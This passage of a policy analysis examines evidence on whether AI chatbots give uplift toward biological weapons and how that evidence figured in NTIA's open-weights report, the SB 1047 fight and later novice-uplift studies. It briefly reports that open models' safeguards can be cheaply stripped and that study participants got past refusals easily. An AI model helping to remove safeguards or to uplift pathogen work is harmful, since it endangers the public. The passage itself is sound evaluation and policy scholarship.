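| NTIA's claim | Source in the note |
|---|---|
| It is hard to monitor people who alter open models unless they upload the result | RAND, with a public comment |
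| Chatbots can act as chemistry experts, and further training of open ones could add to the risk | RAND |
| It "remains unclear" how the CBRN information from open models compares with closed models and search engines | RAND |
| No current models offer uplift over the internet | AlphaFold, as a counterpoint |
| Earlier CBRN tests may not cover all the relevant models | RAND |
| Making a weapon also takes physical work, expertise and equipment | Terwilliger and colleagues in the PDF, RAND on the web page |

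In the third and fifth rows, NTIA used RAND quite carefully, as evidence that little was known. The sentence in the fourth row contradicts the one in the third, because NTIA could not know that no model did better than the internet if the comparison between models and search engines remained unclear.

None of the notes to the public-safety chapter cites OpenAI's study of GPT-4 or any other developer's uplift trial. Meta published its trial of Llama 3 only a week before NTIA's report, probably too late for the agency to use. NTIA could have learned of OpenAI's results from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, which it cites repeatedly. A footnote in that paper summarises the RAND and OpenAI studies together, but NTIA gives no sign that it relied on this footnote.

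Judging from the surrounding notes, the source is therefore most likely RAND, whose study NTIA was clearly using. If so, the government was relying on an outside research institute, not repeating a developer's assurance. The federal sentence said that no model offered any uplift, a stronger claim than OpenAI's "at most a mild uplift" from GPT-4, and NTIA could not easily have written it if it had taken OpenAI's study into account.

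### What the sentence left out

NTIA wrote "no current models" in July 2024, but RAND had tested two chatbots from the summer of 2023. RAND did not name them, so a reader could not tell whether either was open. NTIA's own report included evidence that models could improve a lot in a year. In it, NTIA noted that the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 outperformed the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on a number of benchmarks.

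"These tasks" is also a broad phrase, which in context refers to CBRN activity in general, including help in the laboratory. RAND and OpenAI had studied only biological threats, and neither had tested laboratory work. NTIA points out that information may not be the highest barrier to making a weapon, but that does not show that chatbots help with none of the steps.

The largest omission for a decision about open weights is that RAND had tested its two chatbots only with their safeguards in place. NTIA cites the cheap removal of Llama 2's safeguards and says that anyone with the weights can make this kind of change more easily than a user of a closed model can.

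RAND's twelve plans were too few to rule out a real improvement. NTIA omits that uncertainty and presents a failure to detect an effect as a finding that there is none.

To keep to the evidence, NTIA might have written, "One study of two chatbots from 2023, with their safeguards on, detected no significant improvement in plans for biological attacks, but it was too small to rule out a moderate one." That would have been clumsier but consistent with the rest of the chapter. Even changing "no current models offer" to "no study has shown" would have been much more accurate, though NTIA would still have needed to mention OpenAI's footnote about total accuracy.

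### What NTIA recommended

NTIA is more careful in its *Recommendations* chapter, where it finds there is not enough evidence on marginal risks to conclude that restrictions on weights "are currently appropriate, nor that restrictions will never be appropriate in the future". It advises the government not to restrict open weights now, to keep the option of doing so for some classes of future model, and to monitor the risks actively in three steps.

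1. **Collect evidence.** The government should do and fund research, encourage audits and, where appropriate, require them, and keep a list of specific risks. Each risk should have indicators to watch, thresholds for those indicators, and possible responses.
2. **Evaluate it.** Officials should compare the indicators with the thresholds and track how far open models lag behind closed ones.
3. **Act on the evaluation.** If the marginal risks substantially outweigh the marginal benefits, the government should consider restricting access to models, or taking other measures such as controls on physical materials.

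An appendix gives an example of how this could work. Suppose someone with a specialised master's degree could use a chatbot to make a weapon from materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal restrictions. The government should then consider restricting that class of model or the materials. If the person needed a specialised doctorate and the supplier was subject to light legal controls, the government should "do nothing". NTIA offers this only as an illustration of the process and leaves the real thresholds to specialists. Still, the example specifies in advance what result would lead a government to act, which none of the 2024 uplift studies did.

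The monitoring depended on noticing a danger in closed models before it appeared in open ones. NTIA called the interval between the two the "policymaking runway", and commenters disagreed about its length. The Center for AI Policy put it at about a year and a half, and Unlearn.AI, a company that works on AI for clinical trials, at six months to a year. Stability AI, which releases open models, said open developers had once taken about 28 months to catch up with a closed model but more recently eight to ten. Meta said nobody could give a general estimate. If the shorter figures were right, the government would have had less than a year to detect a new ability, decide it was dangerous and bring in a rule.

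NTIA also wrote that the government currently lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively, and much of its advice was to build that capacity. Its case for waiting therefore depended on capacity that did not yet exist. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, soon cited the report in arguing against SB 1047.

NTIA considered a hands-off approach, in which the industry would develop its own methods for detecting and reducing risk, and noted that several developers already had frameworks for doing so. It rejected this option partly because it would make it harder for the government to understand the risks. It called instead for government criteria for which models should be tested before their weights are released, with public results where possible. In a note, it cited its earlier advice that independent audits should replace "sole reliance on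 internal self-assessments".

### How much depended on the evidence about risk?

The no-uplift sentence probably did not decide the matter. NTIA did not conclude that open models were safe, but wrote that models were changing too fast for anyone to say whether their marginal risks exceeded their marginal benefits, or the reverse. The report's statement that the comparison with search engines was unclear is enough to support that conclusion without the no-uplift sentence.

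Because the evidence was inconclusive, the decision depended on what the government should do by default, and the benefits of openness mattered a good deal. NTIA lists many, including letting small companies build products without training a model, researchers examine and improve models, and hospitals use models without sending patient data to a supplier. Wide use of American open models could also strengthen alliances and American influence over technical standards. Some of these benefits were already visible, but NTIA was cautious about several, and it doubted that open weights would do much for competition among companies that train the most advanced models.

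NTIA also wrote that restrictions could push investment and researchers abroad, and that the risk would remain if other countries allowed the same releases. Some commenters thought that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights. The agency concluded that restrictions would impose substantial burdens and "should require significant evidence of risk". Under that standard, a finding that GPT-4 helped experts slightly would almost certainly not have changed the recommendation.

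NTIA's treatment of sexual images partly supports this reading. It found that open models had already increased the marginal risk of child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent, compared with both closed models and earlier technology. It described offenders producing realistic images in volumes that could overwhelm the police and online platforms. Yet it did not recommend restricting weights on this ground. One reason is that the image models involved had far fewer than 10 billion parameters, so they fell outside the class of models NTIA was reviewing under the executive order. A restriction on larger models would have missed them. Evidence of marginal risk was therefore not enough by itself to produce a restriction, but this case does not show what NTIA would have done about strong evidence on biological weapons.

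The null result still had some influence. If RAND had found that chatbots greatly improved its teams' plans, NTIA could hardly have called the evidence insufficient without explaining why it discounted the study. RAND's finding left the agency free to prefer openness for its other reasons.

NTIA argued for waiting partly because prohibiting the release of weights would limit the gathering of evidence needed to judge the risks. This argument deserves less weight than its others. It is right about research that requires access to a model's internal workings, but it applies much less to uplift trials, since OpenAI had run one on a closed model, including a version without refusals. NTIA also discusses structured access for researchers, which could provide some of the missing evidence without a public release. It recognised that if the government waited, proof of a danger might arrive only after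 the release that created it.

### Zuckerberg's letter

On July 23, 2024, a week before NTIA published its report, Meta released Llama 3.1, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Most of the letter is about benefits to software developers, to Meta and to the world. Zuckerberg also wrote that Meta tests its models rigorously before release to find out whether they could cause meaningful harm. He argued that because models learn from information already on the internet, one should begin by asking whether a model makes more harm possible than a quick web search does.

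The comparison is reasonable, but his reason for it is weak. A model trained only on public information can still be more useful than a search engine, because it can select what matters, explain it and answer follow-up questions. The chatbot in the SUV experiment, for instance, saved people time on routine questions. NTIA had this possibility in mind when it warned that future models might pose risks by synthesising information.

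Zuckerberg's baseline was in one respect more demanding than NTIA's. Under his test, a model would be a concern if it helped an attacker more than a search engine did. Under NTIA's, anyone arguing for restricting its weights would also have to show that it added to the risk from closed models and existing open models. A new model passes those comparisons more easily as other models improve.

The letter contained no test results, and Meta's paper on Llama 3, published the same day, included few details of its trial. Zuckerberg added that because the models were open, anyone could test them independently. That is an advantage over closed models, but outsiders could start testing only once the weights were public, when Meta could no longer withdraw them if the tests went badly. Under NTIA's proposal for testing against government criteria, at least some of that testing would have happened before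 the release.

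## Which assurances were used against California's SB 1047?

Opponents of SB 1047 rarely relied on developers' test results. None of the main letters against the bill cited an uplift trial directly. Representative Zoe Lofgren came closest, by citing *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, which mentions two such trials in a footnote. Most opponents argued that the bill would cost too much, make developers responsible for other people's misuse, discourage the release of model weights, or do a job that belonged to the federal government. The one developer assurance that played a clear part was OpenAI's statement that it had already made voluntary commitments on safety and testing.

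### What the bill required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024, and the state Senate passed an early version 32 to 1 in May. Legislators amended it several times, with substantial changes in August. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if training it took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

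Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in its uplift trial, according to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*. That is less than half of SB 1047's threshold, so the bill would not have covered the model. SB 1047 mostly concerned models that developers had yet to train. A null result from 2023 or 2024 is weak evidence about those models unless one assumes that they would be no more helpful than their predecessors.

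The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms". These were mass casualties from a CBRN weapon, mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, similar losses from a model that committed what would be a serious crime with little human supervision, and other harms of comparable gravity. A developer had duties at three points:

- **Before training**, it had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut down any copies it controlled, and write a safety and security protocol. It had to publish the protocol with sensitive parts removed.
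- **Before release**, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
- **Afterwards**, it had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, send the state attorney general a signed statement of compliance, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

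The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for a repeat violation. The bill also protected whistleblowers and proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

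Several of the best-known objections concern provisions that legislators later removed. Earlier versions required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk and to certify their risks under penalty of perjury. They also created a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. The final text requires "reasonable care" instead and drops the perjury clause and the division. Some of the division's powers went to an existing state agency and a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models.

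A clause in the final text would have let a developer use evidence of no uplift in its own defence. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find without a covered model. This was in effect a marginal-risk test, with the internet and smaller models as the baseline. The baseline left out other covered models, so a developer could not excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's equally dangerous covered model. If a model gave people nothing they couldn't find with a search engine, its developer would have had little to fear from liability for what they did with the information. The developer would still have had to write a protocol, run tests and pay for an audit. Someone who believed the no-uplift findings could reasonably object to the cost of that work, but had less reason to object to the liability.

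The Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15 on August 28, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office (*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, 2024). The Senate gave final approval the next day, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29.

### Cost, liability and open weights

In June 2024 Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, wrote to Wiener that the bill would create "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. He said there were no benchmarks for the safety testing the bill called for, that its demands on open-source developers were unrealistic, and that small businesses would suffer. An August CalMatters article on the opposition also reported Meta's argument that developers would stop releasing models openly for fear of being held responsible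 for every use of them. The passages these outlets quoted contain no claim about uplift.

About a month later Meta published the null result of its Llama 3 trial and judged the risk of release to be low. The two positions are compatible, because a company may trust its tests enough to release a model and still not want a court to judge those tests by a standard that nobody has written. But Meta was asking the public to rely on the kind of testing that it had told a legislator was too immature to require.

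In *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, the AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that includes IBM and Meta and promotes open AI development, opposed an early draft of the bill. That draft had a "limited duty exemption", which would have freed a developer from some duties if it determined before training that its model would not have a hazardous capability, even if outside experts fine-tuned it to bring one out. The Alliance said that few models, if any, would qualify, because fine-tuning could introduce almost any capability. An Assembly committee later proposed dropping the exemption, and the final bill doesn't contain it.

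The exemption would have given a no-uplift finding legal force, but the Alliance, which included Meta, said its members could not produce one. This doesn't contradict Meta's trial, which tested a finished model. The exemption required a prediction about an untrained model, including how other people might modify it. Anyone can modify a model with open weights, so the Alliance's objection was also a good reason to be cautious about trials of unmodified models.

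On safety, the Alliance wrote that open source had historically been more secure because outsiders can examine the weights and find flaws. It attributed this view to 25 experts from industry, academia and civil society, and to more than 1,200 signatories of a joint statement. The 25 may well be Kapoor and colleagues, who fit the description. If so, the Alliance left out their finding that open models had already added considerably to the risk of nonconsensual sexual images.

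Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that support open development, compared AI models to word processors. They wrote that the developer of a word processor cannot give assurance that nobody will use it to draft a ransom note. The analogy assumes that a model gives an attacker about as little uplift as a word processor gives a kidnapper, who could write the note by hand. It fails if the model supplies expertise that the attacker lacks.

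Anthropic (2024) used a similar comparison to reach the opposite conclusion in its letter of July 23. It agreed that no court should blame a laptop manufacturer for an attack that a terrorist planned on a laptop, because the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent it. But Anthropic argued that a developer can train a model to refuse, and so has a duty to look into catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it. That reasoning suits closed models better than open ones, because anyone can remove an open model's refusals. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it would have found the duty easier to meet than Meta would.

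On August 2, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had investments in nearly 100 AI companies, sent Wiener the longest list of complaints. It objected to the perjury clause, the vague terms, the "kill switch" and the treatment of open-source models, and it argued that the bill violated the US Constitution by burdening commerce between states. It called the bill's burdens "tremendous" and its benefits to California "essentially nil".

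"Essentially nil" was the firm's claim about the law, not a finding about marginal risk, and the firm cited no study of what AI models could do. Federal statutes already forbid people to make biological weapons or launch large cyberattacks, so in its view another statute would add little. But those statutes punish attackers, while SB 1047 dealt with the precautions of a company whose product an attacker might use. The existing statutes don't make such a bill redundant, just as a law against poisoning doesn't make rules on storing poisons redundant.

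Some of its evidence was also weaker than it looked. To show that start-ups would exceed the $100 million threshold, it cited start-ups that had raised more than $100 million, but raising that much is different from spending it to train one model. It also warned that at least three existing models had passed 3 × 10²⁵ operations, but that figure applied to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered. Its concern about open weights was more justified, because the final bill still made the original developer responsible for taking reasonable care over altered copies. As Understanding AI pointed out, a cautious lawyer might advise Meta to keep its largest models closed.

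According to CalMatters, Google wrote that the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. More than 130 start-up founders and the start-up investor Y Combinator signed a letter warning that vague language in the bill could "kill California tech".

### Lofgren and the missing evidence

Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, represented a San Francisco Bay Area district. On August 7, she wrote to Wiener that the bill was "heavily skewed" toward hypothetical existential risks and neglected misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes and lost jobs (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Citing Kapoor and colleagues, she wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models cause mass casualties or lead to harmful weapons.

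Lofgren's citation of Kapoor and colleagues is the closest any opponent came to using a no-uplift finding against the bill. The link is indirect, because Kapoor and colleagues summarised the RAND and OpenAI trials in a footnote and Lofgren cited the paper as a whole. She may not have had the footnote in mind, since the main text also supports her sentence. There, Kapoor and colleagues wrote that research was insufficient to characterise the marginal risk of open models.

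Lofgren's claim was literally correct, since nobody had evidence that an AI model had caused mass casualties. But she went further than Kapoor and colleagues by treating the risk as hypothetical. Direct evidence of mass casualties could exist only after some had occurred, so a preventive law that required it would come too late. It would have been fairer to ask for evidence that models were gaining dangerous abilities, but the 2024 trials were too small to settle much on that question.

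She also cited NTIA's report, but only for its advice to monitor the risks of open weights and not restrict them, which she used to criticize the bill's effects on open-source development. She did not repeat the report's claim that no current models offered uplift.

In the rest of her letter, she wrote that the science of AI safety was in its infancy and that the bill relied on government guidance that did not yet exist. She feared that developers would stop releasing open models because they would be liable for misuse, and that requiring models to have an off switch would deter anyone who wanted to build a product on them. She warned that companies might leave California or withhold models there, as Meta had recently withheld one from the European Union. She supported CalCompute and the whistleblower protections.

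After the August amendments, Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, another Bay Area Democrat in Congress, wrote to the speaker of the Assembly (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). They welcomed the changes but still saw a "lack of evidentiary basis" for such a restrictive law. This time, instead of Kapoor and colleagues, they cited a paper on disagreements within AI safety research, testimony from the linguist Emily Bender, and a study by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues that they said had debunked claims of "emergent capabilities" in language models. Schaeffer and colleagues examined whether models acquire abilities suddenly as they grow or only seem to because of how researchers score them. A model that improves gradually can still become dangerous, so the study has little bearing on whether SB 1047 was needed.

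In their better argument, which was about weapons, they recommended federal controls on the physical tools an attacker needs and pointed out that people in California could download a model released in another state. The point about physical tools resembles one by Peppin and colleagues, who wrote that information is an early step in a long chain. It doesn't depend on showing that models offer no uplift, because controls on materials work however well informed the attacker is. But it is a reason to have such controls, and California could have had them alongside SB 1047. The point about downloads is weaker, because the bill defines a developer by the model a company trains and doesn't mention where the training happens.

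### OpenAI and the case for federal rules

OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener a letter on August 21, signed by its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. The letter does not mention the uplift study of GPT-4 that OpenAI had published less than seven months earlier, and it does not claim that the risk of AI-assisted weapons is low.

OpenAI mainly argued that CBRN risks are a matter of national security, which federal agencies have the expertise to manage. It wrote that policy would be less effective if states competed for the same few experts, and that federal rules would help the US stay ahead of China. It also quoted Lofgren's warning that companies might leave California or not release models there, but not her comments on the lack of evidence.

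It would have been awkward for OpenAI to argue that a risk was serious enough to need the White House, the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies while also citing its own study to suggest that the risk was negligible. The study's result, "at most a mild uplift", would also have raised questions about what "mild" meant. OpenAI clearly left the study out, but these explanations are guesses.

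OpenAI relied instead on assurances about conduct. It cited the voluntary commitments on safety and testing that it and other leading companies had made to the White House in 2023, and said these reinforced its existing practices. It also listed three bills in Congress that it supported, which it said would give the federal AI Safety Institute congressional backing, widen access to AI research resources, and improve AI education. None of the bills would have required developers to test a model or barred them from releasing one, so in practice OpenAI was asking California to wait for federal rules that the bills it endorsed did not contain.

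*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), dated the next day, was shorter. The Chamber called the bill premature, said it would duplicate federal work, and worried about open-source models and small firms. Its evidence was economic, consisting of a McKinsey estimate that generative AI could contribute $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year and the Chamber's own survey on AI in small businesses. It also cited concerns about the bill's scope from Lofgren and Ro Khanna, another Bay Area Democrat in Congress.

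### Anthropic's two letters

Anthropic more or less agreed with the bill's opponents that the models of the day added little danger, but it still wanted a law. In its July letter, it wrote that present-day systems were "in most cases not yet capable" of catastrophic harm, but that the trend made it very likely they soon would be. It also thought private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage the risk.

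Anthropic would not support the bill as written. It wanted the state to stop prescribing what went into a safety protocol and to act mainly after a catastrophe, by holding a developer liable if a poor protocol had contributed. Anthropic had spent months writing its own safety framework and found many ambiguities the first time it applied the framework to a product. It argued that if officials had fixed the details in law at that stage, they might have locked the industry into poor practices. This is a better argument for flexibility than Meta's complaint that no standards existed, because Anthropic also explained how a law could work without set standards.

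Legislators adopted many but not all of Anthropic's amendments. On August 21 the company told Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It said its work with biodefence and cybersecurity experts suggested that serious misuse might be possible within one to three years. It gave no results from that work and did not mention its trial of Claude 3 in either letter.

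Anthropic's August letter to the governor also said that nothing stopped companies from making misleading statements about the tests they ran under their safety protocols, and that neither the public nor lawmakers could verify the results. The bill would have required companies to be honest about these tests. Anthropic, which publishes such results itself, did not accuse anyone of dishonesty, but its point applied to every test result in this debate.

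The letters on both sides compare as follows:

| Who wrote, and when (2024) | Main arguments | Evidence offered | Position on present risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, June (against) | No testing standards; open source; small firms | None that the Washington Examiner or CalMatters quoted | None that they quoted |
| AI Alliance, on an early draft (against) | Infeasible duties; open source; liability | Expert statements on openness | Open source is the more secure approach |
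| Andreessen Horowitz, August 2 (against) | Start-ups; liability; vagueness; Constitution; open source | Data on investment and computing power; case law | None on models; says existing law covers the harms |
| Lofgren, August 7 (against) | Immature science; open source; liability; economy | Kapoor and colleagues; NTIA on open weights | "Little scientific evidence" of mass harm |
| Lofgren and Eshoo, August 19 (against) | Immature science; physical controls; open source; federal role | Papers on AI safety research and emergent abilities; testimony | Misuse "speculative" |
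| OpenAI, August 21 (against) | Federal role; competition with China; economy | Voluntary commitments; Lofgren on the economy | CBRN is a national-security risk |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce, August 22 (against) | Premature; duplicates federal work; open source; small firms | Economic estimates; its own survey | None |
| Anthropic, July 23 (for, if amended) | Flexible rules; liability after harm | Experience with its own framework | Mostly not yet capable, but likely soon |
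| Anthropic, August 21 (benefits likely exceed costs) | Honesty about tests; incentives for safety | Unpublished work with experts | Serious misuse possible in 1–3 years |

### Wiener's replies

Wiener answered Lofgren on August 11 in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), writing that developers of the most advanced models had themselves acknowledged the risks. He cited the March 2023 system card for GPT-4 and July 2023 Senate testimony by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both identified CBRN capabilities as a potential threat from their models. It would be odd to trust developers' reassurances but ignore their warnings.

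A warning that something is possible is not a measurement, however, and Wiener was also selective. By August 2024 OpenAI had its "mild uplift" study, which was more recent than its system card, but he did not discuss it. He also quoted an expert who had tested a model intensively and said such tools had gone from "absolute crap" to "quite good" within a year. That remark is relevant to how fast models were improving, but it does not compare them with an internet search, a weakness that Kapoor and colleagues had criticised in earlier work.

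Wiener answered the charge that the bill neglected present harms by saying that California's legislature usually handles problems in separate bills. He listed nine others from that session, on subjects such as deepfakes, election misinformation and automated decisions, and added that some of the companies opposing SB 1047 also opposed some of those bills. He told Lofgren that the shutdown rule applied only to models in the developer's possession. Andreessen Horowitz had read the July text differently, but the final version plainly limits the duty to models that the developer controls.

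His most effective reply concerned the voluntary commitments, which opponents had relied on. He wrote that the heart of the bill was to require the largest companies to carry out safety evaluations that they had "repeatedly committed to perform". If companies were already doing the tests, a law requiring them would add little cost, so a heavy burden would suggest that perhaps companies were not doing them, or not as thoroughly as they implied.

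Opponents could defend their position because they objected mainly to the bill's legal consequences. A company can run tests willingly and still fear a lawsuit over whether it took "reasonable care", especially when experts disagree about which tests matter. Anthropic, which ran such tests and asked for weaker enforcement, held this view in July. But a promise to run tests does not support an objection to how the bill would enforce that promise.

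Wiener gave two reasons not to depend on voluntary action. CalMatters reported that he told legislators nobody knew who would run these companies in five years or what pressure for profit they would face. He also noted that the Republican Party had promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, which OpenAI cited as part of the existing federal effort. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

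Wiener said that OpenAI's letter did not criticise "a single provision" of the bill, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. This is nearly right, since the letter mentioned the protocols, the attorney general's role and the new board only to say that such work belonged to the federal government. Wiener had told Lofgren that, apart from its action on TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology law "since computers used floppy disks". Anthropic likewise told Newsom that it did not expect Congress to act in time.

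### Newsom's veto message

Newsom (2024) cited no uplift trials or studies of what AI models can do. He rejected the view that there was "no problem here to solve" and agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He also said that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing. He therefore adopted neither the strongest version of the low-risk argument nor the strongest version of OpenAI's argument for federal regulation.

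Governor Gavin Newsom's main objection was that the bill regulated models by their size and cost. Smaller, specialised models might turn out to be "equally or even more dangerous", he wrote, and a law that ignored them could give the public a false sense of security. This argument favours a broader law, so it conflicts with the complaint from start-ups and investors that the bill already reached too far. He also criticised the bill for not considering whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Those criteria might suit a law on automated hiring, but they suit weapons risks less well, because the danger there comes from what a model can do for anyone who has it.

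Newsom's message also appealed to evidence, but in a different way from Lofgren. Regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science", he wrote, and he would not accept a solution that lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. Such an analysis would track how abilities change from one model to the next, whereas a no-uplift finding covers only one point in that trend. If Newsom meant what he wrote, a null result on GPT-4 or Llama 3 could not have satisfied him any more than Wiener's quotations did, and the trend that Anthropic had described to him from unpublished work was closer to what he was asking for.

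Lofgren's argument may have reached Newsom's office. She had told Wiener that she supported governance "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and Newsom used the same words to praise the federal AI Safety Institute's work. The match could be a coincidence, but Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in Congress had written to him about the bill on August 15, and her letter of August 7 had been public for weeks. If his staff did borrow the phrase, they adopted her standard of proof but not her claim about what the evidence showed.

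The standard of demonstrable risk is hard to reconcile with the rest of Newsom's veto message. A risk of mass casualties can be demonstrated only by the casualties themselves or by tests good enough to predict them. Newsom ruled out waiting for a catastrophe, so he needed the tests, and SB 1047 would have required the largest developers to run tests and keep the records. After the veto, he convened experts to produce the analysis he wanted, and Wiener returned with a narrower bill, SB 53.

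### How much did no-uplift claims matter?

All seven letters and statements in the table that opposed the bill warned about its effects on innovation, business or the economy. Six argued that it would harm open-source development. At least four objected to liability for what other people did with a model, five said that the necessary tests or standards were not ready, and three wanted the federal government to take the lead. Only Lofgren's two letters argued that the evidence of catastrophic risk was thin, and only the August 7 letter cited a source that discussed uplift.

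Supporters of a veto often asked for evidence without offering any. More than 200 researchers, founders and investors signed an *Open Letter* asking Newsom for rules "grounded in evidence", but cited none. In the comments below it, one signatory dismissed the bill's supporters as "doomsayers who have no evidence" and another complained that the bill addressed "theoretical harms". Neither comment shows that its writer had read an uplift trial. The trials may have made this attitude more respectable, since a published trial that found a large gain would have been an obvious reply to it, but the letters can't be used to measure that influence.

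If RAND, OpenAI and Meta had all found large gains in 2024, Lofgren would have had to drop her claim about scientific evidence, and the Chamber would have found it harder to use the word "premature". Meta's position would have been weakened most, because its case for releasing weights depended on its own finding that doing so was low risk. OpenAI could have sent the same letter, perhaps with more conviction, and the complaints about shutdown rules, vague terms and start-ups would not have been affected. Newsom's objection to the size threshold would also have held, unless the gains had appeared only in the largest models.

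## Did later evidence bear out the assurances?

The reassurances of 2024 rested on the claims that chatbots added little to what a person could already find on the internet, and that information had never been the main obstacle, because making a biological weapon takes laboratory skill that a chatbot can't supply. By the end of 2026 the first claim was badly out of date. The second had held up better than most experts expected in its one large test, but there were new reasons to doubt that it would hold up if the test were repeated with current models.

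### What reviewers believed at the end of 2024

Peppin and colleagues made both claims in their December 2024 review. Four of the 13 people who wrote it worked for companies that develop language models, three at Cohere or its research arm and one at Mistral AI. The others came from Stanford, MIT, Princeton, Cambridge, Ashoka University in India and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. Two of them, Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, had led the work on marginal risk.

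They concluded that the available evidence did not support popular fears about AI and biological weapons, since by their count no study that used internet access as a baseline had found a significant increase in risk. They noted that the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises the US Congress, had reached much the same view in January 2024. They also wrote that they were drawing no conclusions about future models and that dismissing the possibility of harm would be irresponsible.

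OpenAI, as quoted by Peppin and colleagues, said that o1, a model from late 2024, could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat but did not enable non-experts to create one, because that takes hands-on laboratory skill. In January 2024, OpenAI had based its reassurance mainly on the small benefit it measured from GPT-4. By the end of the year, its reassurance about novices depended on the difficulty of the laboratory work, which none of the trials had tested.

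The literature that Peppin and colleagues reviewed covered GPT-4, Claude 3 and older chatbots, but government testers had seen newer models. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute) published its first overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of testing (*Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, 2025). According to the report, models first matched AISI's PhD-level experts on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024, and later beat them by up to 60%. In late 2024 AISI also saw the first models that could write accurate instructions for experiments, and it later confirmed that such instructions could work in a laboratory. Matching an expert is a different measure from uplift over an internet search, but the null results were already becoming outdated when Peppin and colleagues summarised them.

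### On a computer, a large gain

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 people with little or no experience of biological experiments. Most of the researchers worked for Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, or SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. They set participants eight groups of hard, computer-based biology questions and design problems, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants worked either with the internet alone or with the internet and leading AI systems of early to mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, once Anthropic released it partway through the study, Claude Opus 4.

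Novices with models had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) as novices without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Their accuracy was a little over 17%, about three and a half times the roughly 5% of novices without models. Even the low end of the interval would mean a rise from 5% to about 12%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

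On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 5% without models and 28% with them, while expert virologists using the internet scored 22%. On questions about human pathogens, novices scored 10% without models and 41% with them, while experts scored 31%. On molecular biology, experts scored 33% and novices with models scored 25%.

Models alone often did better than novices using them, the same kind of gap Bean and colleagues found in their medical study. On the molecular biology questions, models alone scored 49%, almost twice the score of novices with models.

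The study has weaknesses. The written and multiple-choice results come from only ten people, who alternated between working with and without models. The other 47 typically completed one long task each. Everyone knew whether they had a model, and a few people found some of the questions online. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison with them may be somewhat unfair.

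Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of the participants with models gave no indication of difficulty in getting past the safeguards, and infer that safeguards hardly reduce misuse. The lack of reported difficulty is weak evidence for so broad a conclusion, but it does suggest that refusals were not what held these novices back, whereas they had held back some of RAND's teams.

AISI found a gap of similar size. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, non-experts with a model were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write feasible instructions for recreating a virus. AISI tested this capability in a real laboratory, so the gain went beyond answers that looked good to a grader. It also found that novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, though that alone does not show how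 many would have succeeded without one.

### In a laboratory, no clear gain

Until 2026, published tests of whether models help people do physical laboratory work were small. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), for instance, describes a pilot that compared beginners using ChatGPT's o1 model and the internet with beginners using only the internet.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a far bigger trial. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off. Participants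 had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to work through tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

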